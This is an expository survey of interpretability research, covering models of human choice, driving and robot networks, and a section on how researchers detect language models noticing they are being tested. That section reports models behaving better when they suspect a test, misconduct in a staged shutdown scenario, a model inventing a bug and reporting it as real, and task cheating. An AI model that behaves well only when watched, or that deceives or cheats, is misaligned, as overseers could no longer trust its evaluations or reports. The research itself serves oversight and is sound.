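The tiny networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to beat the classical models, but the human experiments provided only 150 to 200. Ji-An and colleagues therefore first trained a large "teacher" network on everyone's data, then trained a tiny "student" network for each person to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for that person's choices. A probability of 80% contains more information than a record that someone chose left, so the student needs fewer examples. For one mouse, this method cut the number of trials needed from about 3,000 to 350. A possible drawback is that the teacher's errors about a person will pass to the student.

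The networks that best predicted people's choices had 5 to 20 units, too many to plot, so Ji-An and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each preference changes at each step, given the current preferences and the outcome. The regression revealed effects missing from the classical models. In a task with four options, for example, a reward for one option sometimes lowered the value of the others. Adding such effects to the classical models improved their predictions. But the regression is a linear approximation, so it describes these networks less exactly than the plot describes the two-unit network.

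They also used their plots on an artificial agent, a network trained to get as many rewards as possible in a two-stage task where a choice usually leads to the expected place. Earlier researchers had concluded from its behaviour that it planned ahead using a model of how choices lead to places. The plots looked much more like those of an agent that keeps track of which place is currently giving rewards. Both strategies can produce the behaviour that had seemed to show planning, so telling them apart required examining the internal dynamics.

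A rule read from a network trained on a monkey's choices mainly describes the network, and the monkey's brain may not follow it. *Setting up for failure* (Radmard, Bays and Lengyel, 2025) gives some reason to think it might. The study trained recurrent networks to reproduce the characteristic errors that people and animals make in a task. The networks' internal dynamics correctly predicted qualitative features that other researchers had already reported in recordings from macaques' brains.

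### Repairing a theory with Centaur

Nobody can plot the rule Centaur uses, but researchers can still use its predictions to find where a theory fails, a method called scientific regret minimization. Some human choices are close to random, so failing to predict them isn't a flaw in a theory. But if Centaur predicts a choice well and the theory doesn't, the choice was predictable and the theory has left something out.

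Binz and colleagues used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to explain people's choices in an experiment. Participants chose between two products, each rated positive or negative by four experts of differing reliability. The original study had considered three strategies: adding up the ratings weighted by reliability, counting the positive ratings, and following the most reliable expert who favours one product over the other. DeepSeek-R1's proposed explanation was that people count the positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie.

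This strategy scored 181.7 on the AIC, a measure that penalises both poor fit and extra parameters, so lower is better. It beat all three older strategies but did worse than Centaur, which scored 72.5. The researchers then looked at the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was greatest. In all ten, the participant had picked the product with fewer positive ratings, which a more reliable expert had favoured.

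Suppose that only the best expert likes product A, while the second and third experts like product B. By counting, B wins 2 to 1. The strategy of following the best expert can be written with the weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so A scores 1 and B scores 0.75. The researchers replaced the tie-breaking rule with a mixture:

score = m × best-expert score + (1 − m) × number of positive ratings

If m is 0.9, A scores 1 and B scores 0.875, so this person will tend to choose A. If m is 0.5, B scores 1.375, so they will tend to choose B. When m and the amount of randomness were fitted to each participant, the new formula scored 71.7, level with Centaur.

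The repair is impressive, but the tie with Centaur overstates how well the formula predicts. The researchers fitted the formula to the same choices they scored it on, and they designed it after looking at its predecessor's worst mistakes on those choices. Centaur had never trained on these participants. The AIC's penalty makes up for some of this, but only a test on new participants would show whether the formula predicts as well as Centaur.

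It is also unclear what the formula shows about how people think. Binz and colleagues take it as evidence that people combine two simple strategies rather than add up weighted ratings, but both strategies are themselves weighted sums, so a mixture of them is too. With m at 0.9, the formula gives the four experts the weights 1, 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125. The older weighted strategy fixed its weights at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for everybody, and the data are evidence against those particular weights. Someone who combines two strategies and someone who trusts the best expert much more than the rest would make identical choices.

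The repair also doesn't show how Centaur makes its predictions, just as recovering a world model from an agent's choices doesn't show where in the network that model is.

To find Centaur's own steps, researchers would have to look at its activations. Binz and colleagues suggested using sparse autoencoders, but nobody seems to have published such a study of Centaur yet. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related attempt on an AI agent that puts shapes into buckets according to rules. The autoencoder has to find features that can both rebuild the agent's internal state and predict its next action, which encourages features that matter for behaviour. The agent isn't a model of human choices, but the same method might work on Centaur. In the product experiment, researchers could look for a feature that is active when the best expert disagrees with the majority,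 remove it, and see whether Centaur's predictions move towards the majority's product.

### Searching for a program

A third method is to have a language model write the theory as a computer program. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) summarises the process, in which the language model proposes short programs, usually in Python, and researchers run each one and fit its parameters to human or animal data. The rule for the monkeys, for instance, would take only a few lines. Castro and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, found programs that people can read directly as hypotheses about how humans and animals learn and decide.

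The search can test whether a short rule for a task exists. If a ten-line program predicts choices as well as a large network, the task didn't require a network that large. A failed search is much weaker evidence, since the language model may never have proposed the right program. The search doesn't use any network's activations, so it doesn't explain how any network predicts people.

A rule can be written in code and still be unclear. A neural network, for example, can be written as a few lines of Python and a very long list of numbers. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) argues that searches guided by accuracy often produce programs that are psychologically implausible or have parameters that the data can't determine. If a program multiplies every value by k and then by β, only their product affects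 the predictions. Setting k to 1 and β to 5 gives the same predictions as setting k to 2 and β to 2.5, so neither number alone measures anything about the person.

Kwon and colleagues' system, DisCo, improves programs over many generations. One component rejects structurally invalid programs, and another removes redundant parameters. On three tasks, its programs did about as well as models designed for each task. Without the structural checks, the programs tended to break known constraints on behaviour and were less consistently related to other measures of the participants' cognition, so the most accurate program is not always the most informative.

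### What a short rule costs

In the best cases, replacing a network with a rule loses very little accuracy. The rule for the monkeys nearly matched the two-unit network, and the repaired formula for product choices tied with Centaur, subject to the doubts about that comparison. Both problems are small, with two options and a handful of possible events or ratings. Over Psych-101 as a whole, the existing formulas predict choices much worse than Centaur, and we don't know how much of that gap better formulas could close.

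Ji-An and colleagues measure the complexity of behaviour by the smallest number of network units that gives the best predictions. This number was one or two for most of the animals, and at most four. But it depends on the amount of data, because a larger network needs enough trials to learn from before it can predict better than a smaller one. A person's behaviour may therefore look simple partly because the experiment was short.

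A small number of units doesn't guarantee a short rule, either. The units store the network's memory, and the rule is how the network updates it. Even a network that stores a single number could update it in a way that takes a page to write down. The monkeys' two-unit network happened to be easy to describe.

A short rule is least likely where choices depend on what words mean. To predict which answer someone will choose in a logic problem, a model has to work out what the problem is about and which wrong answers are tempting. The final choice might follow a short rule, such as "people prefer the answer that repeats the wording of the question", but the model would still have to interpret the text to apply it, and that would take most of the computation. Llama could already interpret text before Binz and colleagues trained it on human choices to produce Centaur, so explaining Centaur's predictions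 on such tasks would require explaining much of Llama.

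## What can be read inside cars and robots that watch people move?

Cars and robots predict how people will move mostly from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. How much engineers can read inside such a machine depends first on how they divided up its work.

### Two designs

In a modular system, separate programs detect objects, track them, predict their paths and plan the vehicle's own movements. Engineers can record the labelled quantities that each program passes to the next, such as "bicycle, 40 metres ahead, moving at 5 metres per second". An end-to-end system is one network that turns sensor data into a path or into steering and braking, and its intermediate values need not have labels. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift over the past decade from modular systems to end-to-end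 systems, which companies such as Wayve now use on public streets.

A modular system is easier to read, but it can lose information that doesn't fit its labels. A fatal crash in 2018 shows how.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the system's records to reconstruct how it had labelled her and where it had predicted she would go.

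| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stays still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between staying still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
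| 1.5 | unknown object | stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path using its earlier positions and a goal typical of its label. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the system did not use the earlier positions. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary.

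Suppose someone crosses a road at 1.4 metres per second and the system records a position every second. Two positions under the same label let it calculate the person's sideways speed and predict that they will be 4.2 metres further across in three seconds. If the label changes at every reading, the system has only one position under each label and can't calculate a speed. In Tempe, the label sometimes lasted for more than one reading, but then the system predicted that the woman would travel along the lane, as a car or a bicycle normally would.

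The system never labelled the woman a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that didn't consider jaywalkers. That label might have helped, because the system could predict a crossing from a person's speed if it kept recognising them as a pedestrian, even though it gave pedestrians no goal when they were away from a crosswalk.

The car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour and was still 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before the impact. It could have stopped in about 42 metres within the software's braking limits. When the system predicted a collision, the car was only about 22 metres away. The software then delayed braking for one second, following a rule that Uber had added because of concerns about false alarms. After the delay, it planned only a gradual slowdown, because braking within its limits could no longer prevent the crash.

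The safety driver was also looking down until a second before the impact, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Volvo's own emergency braking was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. In 20 simulations that assumed ideal sensors, it avoided the collision 17 times.

Investigators could read the label, the predicted path and the car's plan at each moment, and they knew the rules connecting them. This is the third rung of the ladder of understanding, and it also allows predictions about new cases. Anyone who knew the rules could have worked out that a moving object with an unstable label would often look stationary. But reading a system's states can prevent an accident only if somebody works out what the rules will do and changes them in time.

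It did make the fault easy to repair. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber had also made many other changes, so this estimate doesn't show how much keeping the history mattered.

The timeline doesn't show what in the lidar data made the labels change. A modular system's records show what its programs pass to each other, but if one of those programs is a neural network, its internal steps are as hard to read as any other network's.

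### Speed and heading

The program that predicts paths is often a neural network. Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, studied three networks that use road users' recent movements, a map and the traffic lights to forecast where those road users will go. Linear probes could identify a road user's type from the activations, as well as whether it was fast or slow, speeding up or braking, and turning left or right. For one network, the speed probe was right 94.5% of the time.

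The steering results are more informative than the probing results, because the networks receive positions, speeds and headings as input and probes can be expected to find them. Taş and Wagner steered the networks along a direction computed from the differences between activations for slow and fast road users. Predicted speeds changed almost in proportion to the amount of steering, with a correlation of 0.99. When they steered toward a higher speed for a car that was about to turn right, its predicted route also changed to fit the lanes.

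Steering could also correct the forecasts. The researchers slowed everyone in a test set to about half their real speed, and the average error of a network's best forecast on this set was 3.27 metres. Steering the network towards 50% lower speeds cut the error to 1.17 metres without retraining.

They extracted another direction that runs from "pedestrian" to "vehicle". It lies only 11 degrees from the direction for speed and 7 degrees from the one for acceleration, where 0 means identical and 90 means unrelated. Steering a forecast towards "pedestrian" is therefore almost the same as steering it towards "slow". The networks may still distinguish the two, because this method finds the largest difference between two groups, which for pedestrians and vehicles is probably speed. Comparing pedestrians with cars that move at walking pace would better show what the networks represent about being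 a pedestrian.

### Inside an end-to-end planner

Engineers often give end-to-end systems auxiliary outputs, such as a map of occupied space or a forecast of other road users' movements. Such an output works much like a probe trained together with the network, so it doesn't show that the planner uses the information.

Gagvani and colleagues instead studied the activations that a planner uses to choose a car's path. The planner receives one camera image, the car's movements over the last four seconds, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It combines these in a vector of 384 numbers, generates 50 possible paths from it, and picks the path with the lowest predicted error. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on this vector and found four groups of features that were often active together. These groups matched left turns, right turns, slow driving straight on and fast driving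 straight on. From the groups alone, the researchers could identify the instruction in 98.3% of scenes.

The instruction was one of the inputs, which makes that figure less impressive. When the researchers recombined images, instructions and past movements, the instructions and movements alone accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the features, and the image contributed to the remaining third.

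The researchers then edited the images by turning green lights red or by adding stop signs or pedestrians. In one scene, turning the light red changed the planned path from driving on to stopping and strongly shifted a few features. To find out whether such features cause braking, they amplified them one at a time. Braking changed in the expected direction 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.17, so the response explains only about 3% of the differences in effect. Braking may depend on several features together, which this test would miss, and flaws in the edited images may have affected the features.

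*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) reports a similar gap in another end-to-end model. In its example scene, the most active features were often not the ones that most influenced the chosen path.

### Robots that repeat a movement

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Engineers make these by further training a model that has already learned from images and text, so that it outputs movements. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, checked whether ordinary concepts remain after this training. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, and the researchers translated those vectors into words. They found neurons associated with words for slowness, speed and height, and held the activations of groups of these neurons at a fixed value while the robot worked.

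In simulation, the "fast" neurons produced movements 28% larger on average than the "slow" ones. On a real robot arm, the "slow" neurons produced the slowest movements and the "low" neurons the lowest lifts. The "fast" and "high" neurons made little difference, perhaps because the model already treated its normal movements as fast and high. Randomly chosen neurons also had little effect.

A robot may use a concept such as "slow" without representing its task in a way that carries over to a new scene. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded a vision-language-action model's activations during one task and copied them into the same model while it faced a different scene and instruction. With π0.5, the robot followed the path from the first task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. Two other models, GR00T N1.5 and SmolVLA, did so 57% and 52% of the time. On a real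 arm, the researchers moved the target object 10 to 15 centimetres before replaying the activations. In all 50 runs, the gripper went to the old position and closed on air or on whatever block was there.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations represent fixed coordinates rather than an understanding of the scene. But in the main experiment, they overwrote two late layers of the part that generates movements with copied activations at every step. If little computation happens after those layers, the copied activations are nearly the movement commands themselves. Replaying them would then repeat the old path even if the robot had originally found the object by sight. Behavioural tests by other researchers support the conclusion better. When they moved objects slightly, π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time, and the older model OpenVLA failed every task.

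A robot can also seem to follow instructions when it is responding to the scene. In one set of tasks, a later version of OpenVLA succeeded 96% of the time with no instruction and 99% with one, presumably because the scene showed what to do. In another set, removing the instruction cut its success from 99% to 12%. Probes could easily read the instruction from the models' activations, but it had little effect on what most of the models did when the scene made the goal clear.

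### What a blind agent remembers

A network can also track something that none of its sensors measure directly. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents to reach a given point in an unfamiliar house while sensing only their own movement. The agents reached 95% of their goals. They had no collision sensor, but a linear probe on an agent's memory could detect with 98% accuracy whether its last step had hit something. A probe using only ten of the memory's 3,072 neurons was 96% accurate. The agents could infer a collision when they tried to move forward and moved less than usual.

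The memory also contained information about the layout of the house, and the researchers could decode a map of the free space from it. After one agent had completed a journey, they copied its memory into a second agent and gave it the same journey. The second agent took shortcuts, skipping detours the first had made. This copying is a form of patching, and it shows that the second agent could use the information in the memory.

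### Looking for an intention

Much like those collisions, an intention is hidden from cameras, but a network might infer it from how someone moves. Nobody seems to have found a representation of intention inside a car's or robot's network yet. The 2026 work on intention instead builds it in as an output, a training target or part of the problem's definition.

Landry and Akhloufi have extended their pedestrian predictor with a graph relating the pedestrian to nearby traffic elements, and report better results than earlier systems on the two most widely used datasets. In both versions, "crossing intention" is only the name of the output the predictor is trained to produce.

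*IGRD* (2026) describes a system that learns skills from videos of people and transfers them to robots. Its designers trained it to form a representation they call "Action Intent". In 200 clips, this representation separated grasping from releasing and brought clips of humans and robots doing the same thing closer together. However, a person may grasp a cup to drink from it or to wash it, so separating these actions does not show that the representation captures the intent behind them.

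*Learning to Assist* (2026), a paper on robots that help with assembly work, treats the worker's intention as a hidden variable that the robot must infer, for example from an outstretched hand. The variable appears in the equations that define the problem, but a robot trained on demonstrations might learn to hand over a part whenever it sees an outstretched hand, without representing the worker's intention.

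According to *VLM-VPI* (2026), both modular and end-to-end driving systems lack explicit reasoning about intention and treat pedestrian behavior as a pattern-recognition problem. But a trained network may develop a component for such reasoning without anyone designing it, as the blind agents developed a collision detector.

Intention is hard to find inside a model partly because researchers rarely know what the person intended. A recording shows only whether someone crossed, so a person who wanted to cross but waited for the car may be labeled as not intending to. Movement alone also predicts crossing well, which sets a high baseline for any probe, as wording did in Garg's analysis of user models.

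A stronger test would use people who stand in the same place and have moved in the same way, but who give different signs that they are about to cross. One might look for a gap in the traffic, and another might fold up a map and pick up a bag. If both signs produced the same internal state, and patching that state into a scene with someone who is only waiting made the car slow down, researchers would have good evidence that the network represents more than movement.

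### Explanations in words

Some driving models write a reason before they choose a path. For example, a model might write that it will slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk. If the path depended on that text, engineers could read the text instead of decoding activations. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the path depended on the text in four models by changing the text and keeping the camera images the same.

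They measured how far each change moved the planned path, subtracted the effect of a rewording that kept the meaning, and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. In the model Alpamayo-1.5, contradicting the stated decision, for instance by changing "left" to "right", moved the path an average of 0.64 metres more than rewording did. Blanking the cameras moved it 3.28 metres, so contradicting the decision had 19% of that effect. The table gives results for three models on the same collection of driving scenes. The last column covers only scenes where the model's original text mentioned going left or right.

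| Model | Effect of deleting the text | Effect of contradicting the decision | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | under 1% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's explanations usually match its path, which makes them look the most trustworthy, but the match doesn't show that one causes the other. They probably match because both depend on the same images and driving instructions. Contradicting the decision in the text affected the path less than deleting the text did. In the fourth model, ORION, contradicting the decision had no more effect than rewording it.

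In Alpamayo-1.5, the path changed with the content of the text, but it ended on the side the text stated in fewer than half of the scenes. That figure may understate how often the path followed the text, because a car that moves left around a parked van and then returns to its lane can end up on either side. A small response to false text can also be appropriate, since a car should rely on its cameras when the text contradicts them.

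Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to remove objects that the models had cited as reasons. The new explanations consistently omitted the missing object, but the path didn't always match them. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation changed from moving right around a stopped truck to moving left because of another vehicle, while the path stayed almost the same.

A driving model can plan better paths without giving better explanations. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 examples. The later version often planned better paths even when an annotator judged that its explanation was no better or didn't fit the scene.

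The researchers then trained a model with a critic that rewards explanations for fitting the scene, following from one step to the next and matching the action. Its faithfulness score was 4% higher than with a method that rewards only agreement between explanation and action, and 18% higher than with training on path error. It also responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model to invented scenes with rare hazards. The response to hazards is better evidence than the score, because the critic rewarded the kind of explanation that scores well. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for a faithful explanation but doesn't guarantee one, since a model can write a consistent explanation and compute its path in another way.

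## How do researchers find out whether a model has noticed that it is being tested?

A chatbot can recognise that a conversation is probably a test and leave this out of its written reasoning. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". The system is sensing its surroundings without being asked to, and often without mentioning it.

Developers test a model before release to predict how it will behave afterwards. If the model behaves well only because it treats the situation as a test, its good behaviour is poor evidence of how it will behave in real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model's output frequently stated that it was being tested.

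Tests have many recognisable features. Exam questions come with lettered options, and staged scenarios can be too neat, presenting a temptation and a motive together. Some benchmarks are so widely used that a model may be able to name them. Any internal state that varies with these features counts as sensing a test in the weak sense used so far. The harder problem is to tell whether a model has recognised a test or only something that tests usually contain.

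### Remarks, answers and activations

Researchers usually have a second language model read the tested model's reasoning and flag remarks about testing. *Value Leakage* (2026) instructs this second model to flag even hedged remarks, such as "this might be a test", and mentions of a "sandbox" or simulated environment. A clear remark is good evidence that the model has noticed the test, though a model that mentions a sandbox may only be describing where its code runs. A lack of such remarks is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't noticed, because it can recognise a test without writing about it.

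Researchers can also ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. This can show that awareness has risen when a count of unprompted remarks would suggest it has fallen. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5. When asked, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned testing unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

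The answers aren't a direct measure of awareness either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a follow-up question lets the model combine clues it had not put together while replying. So Opus 4.6 may have noticed more tests at the time, or it may just be better at working out afterwards that it was being tested. The method also relies on the model answering honestly.

Recording activations avoids both problems in principle, since it can be done while the model is replying and doesn't require asking it anything. Researchers still have to work out what the activations mean.

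### Exam questions that aren't exams

Heidari and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness in six open models. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. At each model's best layer, the probe separated real requests from an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7. The models rarely mentioned testing, and at least 93.9% of each model's replies to the benchmark contained no sign of evaluation awareness.

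The probe's readings barely correlated with which replies contained such signs. All correlations were below 0.19, and for most models a random direction performed just as well. This is weaker evidence of a difference between what models recognize and what they say than it seems, because all these prompts came from one benchmark and the replies contained very few such signs.

Steering along the probe's direction made models talk more about testing, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. But the researchers derived the direction from prompts that mention an evaluator, so it may partly promote the vocabulary of evaluation. Strong steering also damaged some models, and one began to return empty replies.

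A more serious problem is that a probe can classify text as a test just because it is formatted like one. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B in the standard way, with benchmark questions as examples of tests and ordinary chats as examples of real use. When another model rewrote real users' requests as benchmark questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. It also missed every item from a test written as casual conversation. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than tone.

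Devbunova trained a new probe on all four combinations of format and purpose. The probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised all of the conversational test items. These results don't establish that it detects testing, because it could have learned to recognise the sources of the texts instead. The conversational test items came from a different collection than the real chats, and a single language model had rewritten all the requests.

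### Suspicion in the NLA descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested without saying so. They used an NLA, which turns an activation into a paragraph of text. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each conversation and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A grader then checked the descriptions, and a conversation counted as showing awareness if at least one of them referred to a test.

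Anthropic reported in May 2026 that, by this measure, Opus 4.6 showed signs of test awareness in 16% of runs of a test that checks whether it takes destructive actions while coding, although it never said that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

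These percentages show how many conversations had suspicion in at least one of their 50 descriptions, not how strongly the model suspected a test. If suspicion appeared at random in 1 in 1,000 descriptions, about 5% of conversations would be counted (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). If it appeared in 1 in 100, 39% would. Under the same assumption, the 26% for SWE-bench corresponds to about 1 in 170 descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary and recommend using the figures only to compare one set of conversations with another.

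Comparing tests with real conversations helps check whether the NLA's reports of suspicion are made up. NLA output often contains invented details, but if the suspicion were invented at random, it should appear about as often in real conversations as in tests. The low figure for real use is evidence against random invention. It is harder to rule out invention prompted by the text. The NLA's verbaliser may mention a safety test because the activation carries the outline of a story that looks like one, whether or not the model suspects a test. In a separate sample of 50 real coding sessions, the method flagged two, and in both the user was discussing how to design evaluations.

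The researchers also rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to sound more like real use. One question originally asked which of four lettered options an unknown compound was. In the new version, a chemist has just made the compound and wants help working out which of the four it is. Signs of awareness became rarer or stayed the same in all 11 tests, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The model may have become less likely to register that it was being tested, but the results could also be explained by the NLA responding to whether a prompt looks like an exam.

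Without changing the prompt, the researchers steered Opus 4.6 towards and away from a direction for "this is a test". The NLA's output indicated more awareness of being tested when they steered towards it and less when they steered away. The NLA can evidently detect that direction when researchers change it, but it is less certain that the model's own suspicion takes the same form.

The method can also miss test awareness. In a staged scenario where the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, the NLA flagged fewer conversations than simply reading the text did. Sampling only fifty tokens from a reply of thousands may explain some of the misses, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's remark didn't mention a test.

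### "Fake" and "fictional"

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reported related evidence from the J-lens, which translates an activation into a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it will soon be shut down and could prevent this through serious misconduct. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens word lists early in the prompt, before the model had written anything.

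The researchers then removed the patterns for 28 words and word fragments of this kind, including "simulation" and "benchmark", and ran the scenario 180 times. The model wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It misbehaved in 13 runs (7%), compared with none of the 180 runs without the removal. In most of the other runs it still refused, reasoning that the conduct would be wrong whatever its situation.

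The rise from 0 to 13 is unlikely to be due to chance. The usual interpretation is that recognising the test had restrained the model in some runs. The model's written reasoning supports this, since after the removal it tended to treat the shutdown as real. Its perfect record therefore overstated how well it would behave if it believed the situation was real, although most of its good behaviour survived the removal.

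But the removed patterns don't stand only for testing. Elsewhere in the same paper, "fake" appeared in the lens when Opus 4.6 decided to invent a software bug and report it as real. If Sonnet 4.5 uses the pattern for "fake" in a similar way, removing it might also make the model worse at recognizing dishonesty, and that alone could lead to worse conduct. Removing 28 patterns at every position might also impair its judgment more generally. A good control would be to remove equally strong patterns for unrelated words and see whether misconduct still rose.

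"Fictional" is also ambiguous because a model can recognise a story without suspecting a test. The same word should appear when a novelist asks for help with a thriller. Researchers could separate the two cases by comparing the staged scenario with the same events in a chapter that a user has openly asked the model to edit. Patterns that appeared only in the staged scenario would be more likely to reflect evaluation awareness.

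Gurnee and colleagues also compared the two tools on about 94,000 positions in audit conversations with Opus 4.6. They scored each position by how strongly "fictional" and "simulation" appeared in the lens relative to 100 unrelated words. This score separated the positions where the NLA reported awareness from a sample of the others with an AUC of 0.85. The agreement makes it less likely that the NLA's reports are entirely made up, but both tools could still be wrong in the same way, since they use the same activations and story-like text could cause false positives in both. Ten of 16 tests ranked above ordinary Claude conversations on the lens score, so by this measure the other six looked no more suspicious than real use.

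### Checking the tools against a known answer

Nobody has an independent record of when an ordinary model recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* addresses this with a version of the open model Qwen3.5-27B trained to add a specific symbol to its answer whenever it judges that a prompt is a test. The researchers then checked whether they could predict the symbol from the model's activations before it appeared.

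None of the tools worked reliably across four sets of prompts. The best linear probe had a median AUC of 0.66, and the best reading from a question-answering decoder had 0.63. The widest J-lens word list did only a little better. One set contained a Clever Hans cue, because all its prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make" and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.97.

However, the symbol is an imperfect record of suspicion. The model added it to 99.7% of questions from a multiple-choice exam but to only 5% of prompts from a well-known safety test. The symbol's use correlated with the original model's remarks about exam-style questions but not with its remarks about the purpose behind a request. The tools may have failed partly because they were used to detect suspicion of a tester's motives, while the symbol mostly marked exam questions.

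When the model was told in the prompt that the conversation was not an evaluation, the symbol almost disappeared, even on the exam. When it was told instead that it was in real use, the symbol still appeared on 98% of exam questions. That is reasonable, since real users ask exam questions too, but it means that "test" and "real use" are not strict opposites, although many probes assume they are.

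### The newest models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) reports that the model openly remarks on being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, gives a figure that combines internal readings with behaviour. An AI investigator with interpretability tools examines each conversation from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings link the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's conversations reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for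 Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with the 16% and 26% for Opus 4.6, which came from different tests and a looser criterion.

cheema objects that the card gives almost no indication of whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. A judge's opinion that awareness shaped a choice is also not an intervention, and the choice might have been the same without it.

One way to measure how awareness of a test affects a model's behaviour is to tell the model that it is being tested. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that lets models cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

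The effect may differ in other models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing explicit statements of awareness had at most a small effect on the answers of open models. The added line may also have reminded Fable 5.2 to behave well, whether or not it had already recognised the test. Researchers could check this by looking for signs of awareness in the model's activations during runs without the line. If the model cheated less often in the runs with those signs, that would suggest noticing a test has an effect similar to being told about one.

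## How complete could an understanding of such a system be?

Each study so far has looked inside a network for one thing, such as the user's age, a character's outdated belief or a suspicion of being tested. A complete account would also have to cover everything else the network computes. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. In October 2026, a long essay argued that the gap is much easier to close than most researchers had thought.

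### The case for legible neurons

Each neuron in a network's MLP layers adds its own vector to the residual stream. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they seem to respond to unrelated things, which complicates the obvious approach of working out what each neuron does. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons represents features that overlap across them. Researchers would therefore have to separate the features, for example with a sparse autoencoder, before they could study them.

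In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this was a misdiagnosis. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, helped find the original evidence, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. Researchers thought the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that nothing later in the network reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it.

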